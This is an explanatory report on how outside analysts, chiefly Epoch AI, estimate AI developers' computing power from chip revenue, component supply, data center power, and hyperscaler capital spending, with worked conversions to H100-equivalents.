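# Estimating AI developers' computing power from outside: capital spending, chip sales and data centers

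## What outsiders try to measure, and in what units

In the AI industry, compute means the capacity of specialized chips to do calculations. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind), need hundreds of thousands of these chips. They use them to test research ideas, train new models and run finished ones (inference). Most of the chips are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) or Amazon's Trainium chips, and the largest data centers that house them draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Developers seldom publish how many chips they have, so outside analysts estimate the number from company accounts, suppliers' sales, building permits and satellite images.

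Outsiders estimate developers' compute because it is a large part of what makes models better, a premise behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), an open dataset of estimates for the biggest American developers. If the premise holds, knowing a developer's compute helps researchers and governments judge, before it releases anything, how fast it can progress. Lenders and shareholders also have money at stake. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) took its figure from the first public version of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. An updated version put the company's data center commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

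Developers have reasons not to disclose the physical quantities. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and it warned investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute needs and plan accordingly. Anthropic did not give this as its reason for withholding figures, but a company with that concern has little reason to publish them. In its prospectus, Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and named the makes of chip it runs, but gave no figure in gigawatts and no split by chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The physical figures that developers do volunteer are usually for electrical power, and are often vague. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, to start arriving in 2027.

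Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes its estimates for free, along with the models behind them. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, sells more detailed figures to clients and publishes some of them in public posts. Credit analysts assess the same data centers from a lender's perspective, estimating whether a tenant will keep paying and what the chips would be worth if it stopped. These groups read one another's work. Epoch AI warns that its own work is no substitute for proprietary research, and it relies heavily on the analysts' research that is public, so agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

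### From money to research

A full estimate starts with money spent and works out, in turn, how many chips were bought, installed, available to one developer, and used for research. Few estimates include every step, and many start partway through.

Outsiders use company accounts to measure spending. For hyperscalers, the largest data center operators (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), the relevant figure is capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. For a developer that rents its computing power, capex is close to useless as a measure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Anthropic's compute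 bill is an operating expense. It was $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's TPUs) report revenue every quarter. Analysts combine these figures with the companies' remarks to investors and with press reports to estimate how many chips of each type were sold, and to whom.

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. Suppliers book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers. The servers must then be shipped, installed and connected to power. The time between the booked sale and the running chip is called the deployment lag. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts it between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter. Hard evidence is scarce, but CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer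 company that mainly rents out AI chips), gave its installation time as about three months and had cut it to "within weeks" by late 2025. The lag can also rise across the industry, as it did in early 2025, when racks of Nvidia's new GB200 chips reportedly overheated and cloud companies waited months to use hardware they already had.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI found in October 2026. With sales growing this fast, even a short lag between selling chips and running them makes the computing power in use much smaller than the total sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide sales up to the end of 2025 at the equivalent of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. About 16 million of those were running at that date if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

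Applying the same lag to every chip also introduces an error. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips are stored for a year and the rest go straight into service. If cumulative sales tripled to 20 million over that year, an analyst who applied a twelve-month lag to every chip would count 6.7 million running chips. The true number would be about 11.1 million, because a third of the chips sold during the year would already be in use.

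Satellite images, air-quality permits for backup generators and statements by builders offer a check, independent of sales figures, on what has been installed at a site. They are much weaker evidence of whose models run there. AI companies' arrangements with data center owners are often secret, as Epoch AI notes, so estimates for a single developer rely on scattered disclosures. OpenAI published the total power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, with 1.9 expected at the end of 2025. Often the data center's owner reveals who is using it. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, stated in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for capacity in its Colossus data centers. Willison (2026) quoted that passage in May 2026, five months before Anthropic's prospectus came out. Such disclosures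 are incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced a deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, to a CoreWeave press release but found it in none of CoreWeave's securities filings.

Outsiders have the least evidence for estimating how much of a developer's total compute goes to research. Until Anthropic filed, the best company documents came from two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI used their listing documents to separate research spending from the cost of final training runs.

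### Owned, rented and used

A headline about "Google's compute" or "Anthropic's data centers" can refer to chips the company owns, rents or uses, and the three numbers may differ several-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. As of 2026, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google and added SpaceX and CoreWeave that year. Epoch AI assigns all of those chips to the cloud companies in its ownership data, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in a ranking of owners.

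By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 4.98 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that DeepMind's share of the running fleet was about 1.58 million, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. (Epoch AI calculates such intervals by drawing every uncertain input at random many times and keeping the middle 90% of the results.) The remaining chips were awaiting installation, rented out to customers or used for other Google work such as advertising and search. Anthropic is one of those customers, so adding Google's owned compute to Anthropic's rented compute counts some TPUs twice.

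All three terms need qualifying. Epoch AI uses "owned" to mean roughly "controlled", because the legal owner may be a special purpose vehicle, a separate entity that borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to the company that uses them. Developers can lose rented compute quickly. Either party to the Colossus agreements, for example, can end them on 90 days' notice. What counts as "used" is disputed. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and before 2026 OpenAI took 20% of that revenue and did not pay for the chips. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips behind the equivalent services at Amazon and Google and books all the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's bookkeeping and thinks this choice may change its estimates by 10 to 25%. It also counts any chip available to the developer as used, even if the chip is idle.

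### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Analysts usually add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. They convert by comparing chips' rated speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers use for training. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second and the Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

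The speeds on chip data sheets are easy to misread. Nvidia advertises the H100 at double the rate just given, but the chip reaches that speed only with "sparsity", a shortcut for data in which many values are zero. An analyst who halves one chip's figure but not another's will be off by a factor of two when comparing them. The GB200, from the later Blackwell generation, causes more confusion. Its name strictly refers to a module with two GPUs, but industry sources that count GB200s usually mean single GPUs. The usual conversion, 2.53 H100e, applies to one GPU.

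Power can also be counted in different ways. IT power is the peak electrical draw of a data center's computing equipment alone. The whole site needs more, mostly for cooling, and the ratio of its total power capacity to its IT power is called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has evidence on the particular site. Companies tend to advertise a lower figure, the average PUE, which is based on energy consumed over time; Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Some tables instead list the thermal design power of the chips alone, and a whole site draws roughly twice the total for its chips.

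The next step is to convert power to chips. A standard H100 server draws 1,275 watts per GPU, and Epoch AI adds 14% for the computing equipment around the servers, which brings the total to 1,453 watts of IT power per H100. A gigawatt (a billion watts) of IT power therefore supports about 690,000 H100s. The same method gives 2,090 watts per GB200, so a gigawatt supports only 478,000 of those, but each counts as 2.53 H100e, for a total of 1.2 million H100e. The table also covers Amazon's Trainium2 and the case in which the gigawatt describes the whole site.

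| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e in 1 GW of IT power | H100e in 1 GW of site power, peak PUE 1.2 | H100e in 1 GW of site power, peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 690,000 | 570,000 | 490,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 750,000 | 630,000 | 540,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210,000 | 1,010,000 | 860,000 |

One gigawatt can mean anywhere from 490,000 to 1.2 million H100e if the chips and the kind of power aren't specified. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would be 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200, so Epoch AI has to infer the mix from what Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. It also has to guess which kind of power OpenAI meant, and puts the odds at nine to one in favor of IT power.

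H100e measures only arithmetic. When a model writes text, its chips must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. Nvidia's H200 does the same arithmetic as the H100, so it counts as exactly 1.00 H100e, but it has more and faster memory. Customers evidently value this, since the H200 rented for $1.60 an hour in SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey, almost a quarter more than the H100 at $1.30. H100e also doesn't account for networking. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, so 100,000 H100e wired together in one place can handle jobs that would be difficult to run on the same number spread across ten rented sites.

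Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it delivers in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data, other chips and repairs, and a developer with better software gets more work out of the same hardware. Epoch AI does not model utilization, so two developers with equal H100e may be doing quite different amounts of computing.

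## Counting chips from suppliers' revenue, 2022 to 2026

Dividing Nvidia's data center revenue by the average price of its chips gives a rough count of the chips sold. You and Owen (2024), in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, did this for the ten quarters up to July 2024, when Nvidia's data center revenue totaled $111 billion. They assumed that 80 to 85% of it paid for AI chips and the rest for networking equipment, which left about $90 billion for chips. They then treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, at $10,000 to $15,000, and every later chip as an H100 at $20,000 to $40,000. This gave roughly 3 million H100e. About 2.8 million of that came from the H100s, so the total depended heavily on the H100's price, which they knew only to within a factor of two.

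To divide the chips among companies, they used Bloomberg data on big buyers' spending with Nvidia and Nvidia's statement that cloud providers brought in about 45% of its data center revenue. The highest of their four ranges was 12 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, or about 360,000 to 750,000 H100e. That range is presumably for Microsoft, since The Decoder named it as Nvidia's largest customer when reporting on the estimate.

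For Google's TPUs, they relied on two industry research firms. TechInsights had estimated production from the revenue of Broadcom and memory makers, and SemiAnalysis had reported "millions" of TPUs in data centers that drew over a gigawatt. Epoch AI, where You and Owen worked, converted that gigawatt to about 650,000 H100e by assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4, an older model. By these estimates, Google probably owned more AI compute than any other company. You and Owen left out the chips Amazon, Meta and Microsoft design for themselves because they found no public evidence that anyone ran them at large scale.

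Epoch AI has since replaced most of these shortcuts. It published a dataset of chip sales on January 8, 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*), and a dataset of chip owners in April. Both compare chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the 2024 estimate used 16-bit.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into Compute and Networking, so the current model no longer relies on a guess about the split. In fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, Compute revenue was $102.3 billion. This includes software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of Compute revenue comes from hardware. At 97%, Nvidia's hardware revenue that year was $99.2 billion.

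Dividing that money among generations of chips is harder, because Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown. Epoch AI pieces one together from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said, for example, that the Blackwell generation earned $11 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the following quarter. For the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China, Epoch AI relies on China's share of Nvidia's revenue, about 13%. It assigns the remainder to Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200.

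Epoch AI then divides each amount by an average price. It sets a low and a high price for each chip from press reports and analysts' estimates, and takes the geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the middle value. For Hopper chips in 2024, the range is $25,000 to $32,000 and the middle value is $28,200. The table shows the calculation for fiscal 2025 at the middle prices.

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
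|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| Hopper | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |
| All | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | | 3.58 million |

The Hopper count matches Epoch AI's own figure of about 2.7 million for 2024, and Reuters reported that analysts put H20 shipments that year at about 1 million. Nvidia earned more from H20s than from Blackwells, but the Blackwells added more than four times as much compute. An analyst who divided all the revenue by a single price would miss this difference.

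The estimated number of chips is inversely proportional to the assumed price. At $25,000 per Hopper, revenue of $75.3 billion implies 3.0 million chips, and at $32,000 it implies 2.4 million. The 2024 estimate's price range of $20,000 to $40,000 would give 1.9 to 3.8 million. Errors in the split of revenue between chip generations matter less. If $5 billion of the Hopper revenue actually came from Blackwells, Nvidia sold about 177,000 fewer Hoppers and 134,000 more Blackwells than estimated, and total compute rises by less than 5%.

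There is good evidence on prices, but not all of it measures the same thing. SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times in September 2024 that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000, which is below Epoch AI's whole range for that year. Epoch AI's range is higher because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so its revenue includes the servers' other parts. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server cost 38% more than its eight GPUs. This raises the average by much less than 38%, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. The H200 also raises the average, because its extra memory adds about $1,000 to the production cost and perhaps $4,000 to the price, if Nvidia earns its usual margin on it.

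Blackwell prices are less certain still, because most of the chips are sold in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimates the price of a GB200 rack at $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimates about $36,000. Part of that price pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia records as separate revenue. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, and says it widened a narrower range in "a somewhat unprincipled" way. For the GB300, the version with more memory, it adds 10 to 20%.

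Nvidia has disclosed some unit totals, and Epoch AI has adjusted its price assumptions to fit them. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug that had made its model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. With the bug fixed, the model estimated more Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) than Nvidia appeared to have sold. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to its earlier value. The adjustment was reasonable, but it is part of the reason the model agrees with Nvidia's Hopper count.

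### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Until the end of 2025, Google rented out its TPUs rather than selling them, so it had no revenue from TPU sales. Epoch AI therefore starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, places the manufacturing orders and sells the chips to Google. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2025, and its executives indicated that custom chips made up roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion. About 90% of the custom chip revenue came from Google, so Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs.

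The figure for 2024 is firmer because Broadcom's only other big customer for custom chips that year was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's total capital spending grew by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU spending grew at the same rate, it reached $12 to $13 billion, close to the estimate from Broadcom's revenue.

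TPUs have no public price, so Epoch AI estimates one from the cost of the parts. It adds up the costs of the processor, the memory, the packaging that joins them, the circuit board, power delivery and testing. For the TPUv7, which entered production in the second half of 2025, the total is between $4,600 and $5,500. Google also pays Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. The price is the cost divided by one minus the margin, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and $14,300 at 65%.

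Epoch AI uses a margin of 50 to 65%, based mostly on remarks in calls with investors. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, firmly rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50%, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. Epoch AI's median estimate of the TPUv7's price is $12,000, while analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The largest uncertainty may be which TPUs Google bought. A TPUv5e cost about $2,700, less than a quarter as much as a TPUv7. Google reveals little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies on conversations with experts. The resulting estimates can be almost right on spending and still far off on compute. On January 29, 2026, three weeks after releasing the data, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about Broadcom's margin and how quickly production moves from one TPU model to the next. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and Google's estimated spending by 3%, but they raised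 estimated total TPU compute by 36%.

The method became harder in 2026, because Google was no longer Broadcom's only large customer for AI chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s directly from Broadcom, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times that of a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. An analyst now has to estimate several other large customers' spending before working out Google's share of that revenue.

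Outsiders have even less data on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon designs them largely in-house, is not known to have sold them to anyone else, and does not report quarterly revenue from renting them out. The best evidence is Amazon's statement in its results of February 5, 2026, that it had "1.4 million chips landed" of the Trainium2 model. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure probably describes early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI uses 1.4 million as its central estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

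Epoch AI's first estimate, published a month before Amazon's statement, was 2.5 million Trainium2s. It was based on Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's remarks indicated about 714,000 Trainium2s at a site in Indiana and 320,000 at another in Mississippi. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2s these sites held (70 to 85% in the version it later published) and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used (60 to 90%). That version gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. If the site counts are right and the true total was 1.4 million, the two sites held almost three-quarters of all Trainium2s, while the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions imply less than 60%. Cutting the estimate from 2.5 million to 1.4 million chips lowered it by about 0.7 million H100e.

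AMD, the next largest American seller, combines AI chips and ordinary server processors in one revenue line. Epoch AI separates them using a few statements, chiefly one that put AI chip revenue above $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch AI has only other analysts' counts, which differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI uses 800,000.

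### Checking the counts against components

Every AI chip needs silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, in which a manufacturer (usually TSMC of Taiwan) joins the processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI multiplies its chip counts by the amount of each input that a chip needs and compares the results with world supply. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

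Chip counts that implied more packaging or memory than this would be too high. But the limits are loose. At $15 per gigabyte, $35 billion buys enough memory for about 16 million H200s, so we could use the memory figure to detect a large overcount but not an error of 15%.

Components also enter production eight to ten weeks before Nvidia sells the finished chip, and some finished chips remain in stock much longer. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost. If three-quarters of that was AI chips at about $6,400 each, Nvidia had already used components for roughly a million chips it had not yet sold. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably intended for China.

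### Dividing the chips among owners

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to an owner, at least through 2025, because each company kept its own chips. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide among its customers. Nvidia said for most of 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and counts Meta's purchases separately.

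To divide that half among the companies, Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. Epoch AI converts such figures to shares of data center revenue and adjusts them to fit Nvidia's statements and the buyers' capex. For instance, if Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, the portion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen during a year of rapid spending on AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Its estimates for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

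Hyperscalers' share of revenue slightly understates their share of chips, because they pay less per chip. If they buy a share *h* of the chips sold, at a discount *d* compared with other buyers, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5 to 10%. If *h* is one half, hyperscalers therefore get 3 to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies.

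Epoch AI estimates the chips of two smaller owners, xAI and CoreWeave, from data center capacity and company disclosures rather than revenue shares. It counts xAI's chips from the capacity of the Colossus data centers, which had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. CoreWeave discloses its power capacity and, in the documents for its stock market listing, its number of GPUs. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU, close to the 1,450 or so that Epoch AI derives from server specifications. For 2025 CoreWeave gave only the megawatts, which Epoch AI converted to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Including chips that were waiting for power, CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of that year.

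Epoch AI leaves roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute in a category labeled "Other". Dozens of neoclouds may own most of it, including some in which Nvidia has invested. Sovereign AI projects, which governments promote but companies usually own, made up 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and probably overlap heavily with the neoclouds. Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, is one of the few named owners in the category. "Other" makes up about a sixth of the world's total compute across all makers' chips. A developer that rents from small cloud companies could be using some of this capacity, and the ownership data would not show it.

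Chips in China add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute, or a little over a million H100e, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100e, but that total also includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, which Epoch AI counts under the companies that own them.

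### World totals in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The later figure of about 20 million covers sales to the end of 2025, and one more quarter of sales would account for most of the difference. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, showed shipments of about 4.5 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025, made up of 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google's TPUs, and 579,000 from AMD, Amazon and Huawei together.

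Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the compute of these TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Most intervals in the sales data are wider, with the upper end about twice the lower. The totals omit several smaller chip programs, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Intel. Epoch AI believes the omitted programs add up to less than 10% of the world's compute. The totals also still count chips that owners have retired, but Epoch AI expects this to have little effect because chips sold in the last two years make up most of the stock.

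Epoch AI's published summaries for 2026 describe growth more than totals. The combined 8-bit speed of all AI chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for half of that speed by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, twice the compute of the previous quarter.

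The growth rate depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI also rates chips by how many requests from AI agents they could serve at once, when each request draws on a long stored text and adds about a thousand new tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). By that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold over the same year. Memory and the connections between chips matter a lot for serving these requests, and a GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, far more than its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic. These scores describe potential performance, and when Epoch AI checked them against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput.

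## What capital expenditure figures say about compute

Another way to estimate compute is to look at the accounts of the companies that buy AI chips. Most of what a hyperscaler spends on chips and the data centers that house them appears in the capital expenditure (capex) it reports every quarter. Capex also covers buildings that won't hold chips for another year or more, so it gives some indication of future growth.

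Capex includes land, building shells, power and cooling equipment, servers and networking gear. It also includes many things that have little to do with AI, such as offices, Amazon's warehouses and ordinary servers that handle email. Hyperscalers do not report how much they spend on AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate it from the partial breakdowns they give.

Microsoft divides its capex into short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and general-purpose CPUs, and long-lived assets, mainly data center sites. In the quarter that ended in September 2025, it spent $34.9 billion, about half of it on each kind, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), an advisory firm. A year later it spent $45.2 billion, about three-quarters of it on short-lived assets, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Total capex rose by 30%, while spending on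 short-lived assets almost doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of the increase paid for CPUs, higher prices and the replacement of old servers rather than additional AI compute.

### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) put the combined 2026 capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at well over $700 billion. The table shows the latest figures for three of them. Alphabet's figures come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and Meta's come from its October 21 results (Meta, 2026).

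| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Guidance for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | A significant increase |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $170 billion | An increase in the fiscal year to June 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | No figure yet |

The three forecasts add up to $500–520 billion, which leaves at least $180 billion for Amazon.

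These forecasts may prove wrong even with only one quarter of the year left. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that Alphabet would have to spend another $63 to $73 billion between October and December to meet its plan. That is 23 to 42% more than it spent in the previous quarter. Alphabet and Meta spent more on capex in that quarter than their businesses generated in cash, so their growth in 2027 will depend partly on their savings and on how much investors will lend them.

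### The cost of a gigawatt

To convert capex into compute, an analyst needs to know what a data center costs. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and construction, including land and utility works, for the other $12 billion. A gigawatt of total site power costs less, typically $30 billion, because it supports fewer servers.

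The chip prices in the previous section allow a rough check of the larger component. A gigawatt of IT power supports about 478,000 GB200s, which would cost $17.8 billion at $37,200 each, or about 690,000 H100s, which would cost $19.5 billion at $28,200 each. Either total leaves several billion of the $26 billion for networks and the other parts of the servers, so the estimate is plausible. The two totals are also close, which fits Epoch AI's finding that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Epoch AI therefore uses the same cost per gigawatt for every site, whatever its chips or opening date.

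Other estimates are somewhat higher. The Star's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* (2025) put the capital cost at more than $40 billion per gigawatt but did not specify the kind of power. Actual costs also vary with the local labor market, tax breaks and the price a buyer negotiates for its hardware.

Even when the cost per watt is constant, the cost per unit of compute depends on the chip. The same $38 billion buys 75% more compute with GB200s than with H100s. An analyst can convert dollars to gigawatts without knowing which chips a company bought, but needs that information to convert gigawatts to H100e.

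### Meta's capex in 2025

Meta is a good test case because it uses most of its data centers itself and has no large cloud business. Its capex in 2025 was $72.2 billion, just above the range of $70 to $72 billion that it had forecast that autumn, as reported by Newsday (2025). If all of that money had gone to AI data centers that opened the same year, the calculation would be:

- $72.2 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt = 1.9 gigawatts of IT power
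- 1,900 megawatts × 945 H100e per megawatt = 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI estimated the figure of 945 H100e per megawatt for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, with a mix of about three Hopper chips to every two Blackwells. Its estimates of chip purchases imply that Meta added about 1.5 million H100e in 2025, 300,000 fewer than the capex would allow.

At the same rates, 1.5 million H100e would need about 1.6 gigawatts and cost $60 billion. The gap is therefore worth about $12 billion, or a sixth of Meta's capex. Offices, ordinary servers and Meta's own AI chips, which Epoch AI's count omits, could account for some of it.

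Construction for later years could account for all of it. Suppose Meta pays for each building a year before it pays for the chips inside, and adds 1.9 times as much capacity in 2026 as in 2025, in line with its capex forecast. For every gigawatt that opened in 2025, Meta would then have paid $26 billion for servers and networks, plus about $23 billion for the next year's buildings. At $49 billion per gigawatt, $72.2 billion would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts, or 1.4 million H100e. This is slightly less than the estimate from chip purchases, and the calculation leaves no money for offices or ordinary servers.

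The gap of 300,000 H100e is smaller than the uncertainty about which chips Meta bought, since 1.9 gigawatts could power anywhere from 1.3 to 2.3 million H100e, the same range as for OpenAI. The gap is therefore not evidence that Epoch AI missed some of Meta's chips or that Meta bought chips and left them idle. The 1.8 million is also a ceiling only if Meta paid for its buildings out of capex. If it had rented all of them under leases that capex leaves out, it could have spent the whole $72.2 billion on servers and networks, enough for 2.8 gigawatts.

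The rough agreement between the two methods does not confirm Epoch AI's count either, because Epoch AI had already adjusted Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to fit Meta's capex.

### Leases and late deliveries

Companies define capex differently, mostly in how they treat leases. If a lease covers most of an asset's useful life, accountants usually class it as a finance lease and treat it much like a purchase on credit. Other leases are operating leases, whose rent is an ordinary expense that neither Microsoft nor Meta includes in capex. Microsoft counts the full amount of a finance lease when the lease starts. In the quarter that ended in June 2026, it reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. Meta counts only the finance lease principal it repays each quarter. For a 20-year, $10 billion finance lease, Microsoft would record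 $10 billion at the start, while Meta would record an average of $500 million a year.

A change in an accounting estimate can move a lease from one category to the other. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years. American companies commonly class a lease as a finance lease if it runs for at least three-quarters of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease on a new building meets that test if the building is expected to last 15 years, but not 25. Microsoft said that more of its future leases would therefore fall outside capex. For this reason alone, it cut its forecast for 2026 from the $190 billion that Directions on Microsoft (2026) had reported in April to about $175 billion. At $12 billion per gigawatt for construction, the $15 billion difference corresponds to the buildings for more than a gigawatt of IT power.

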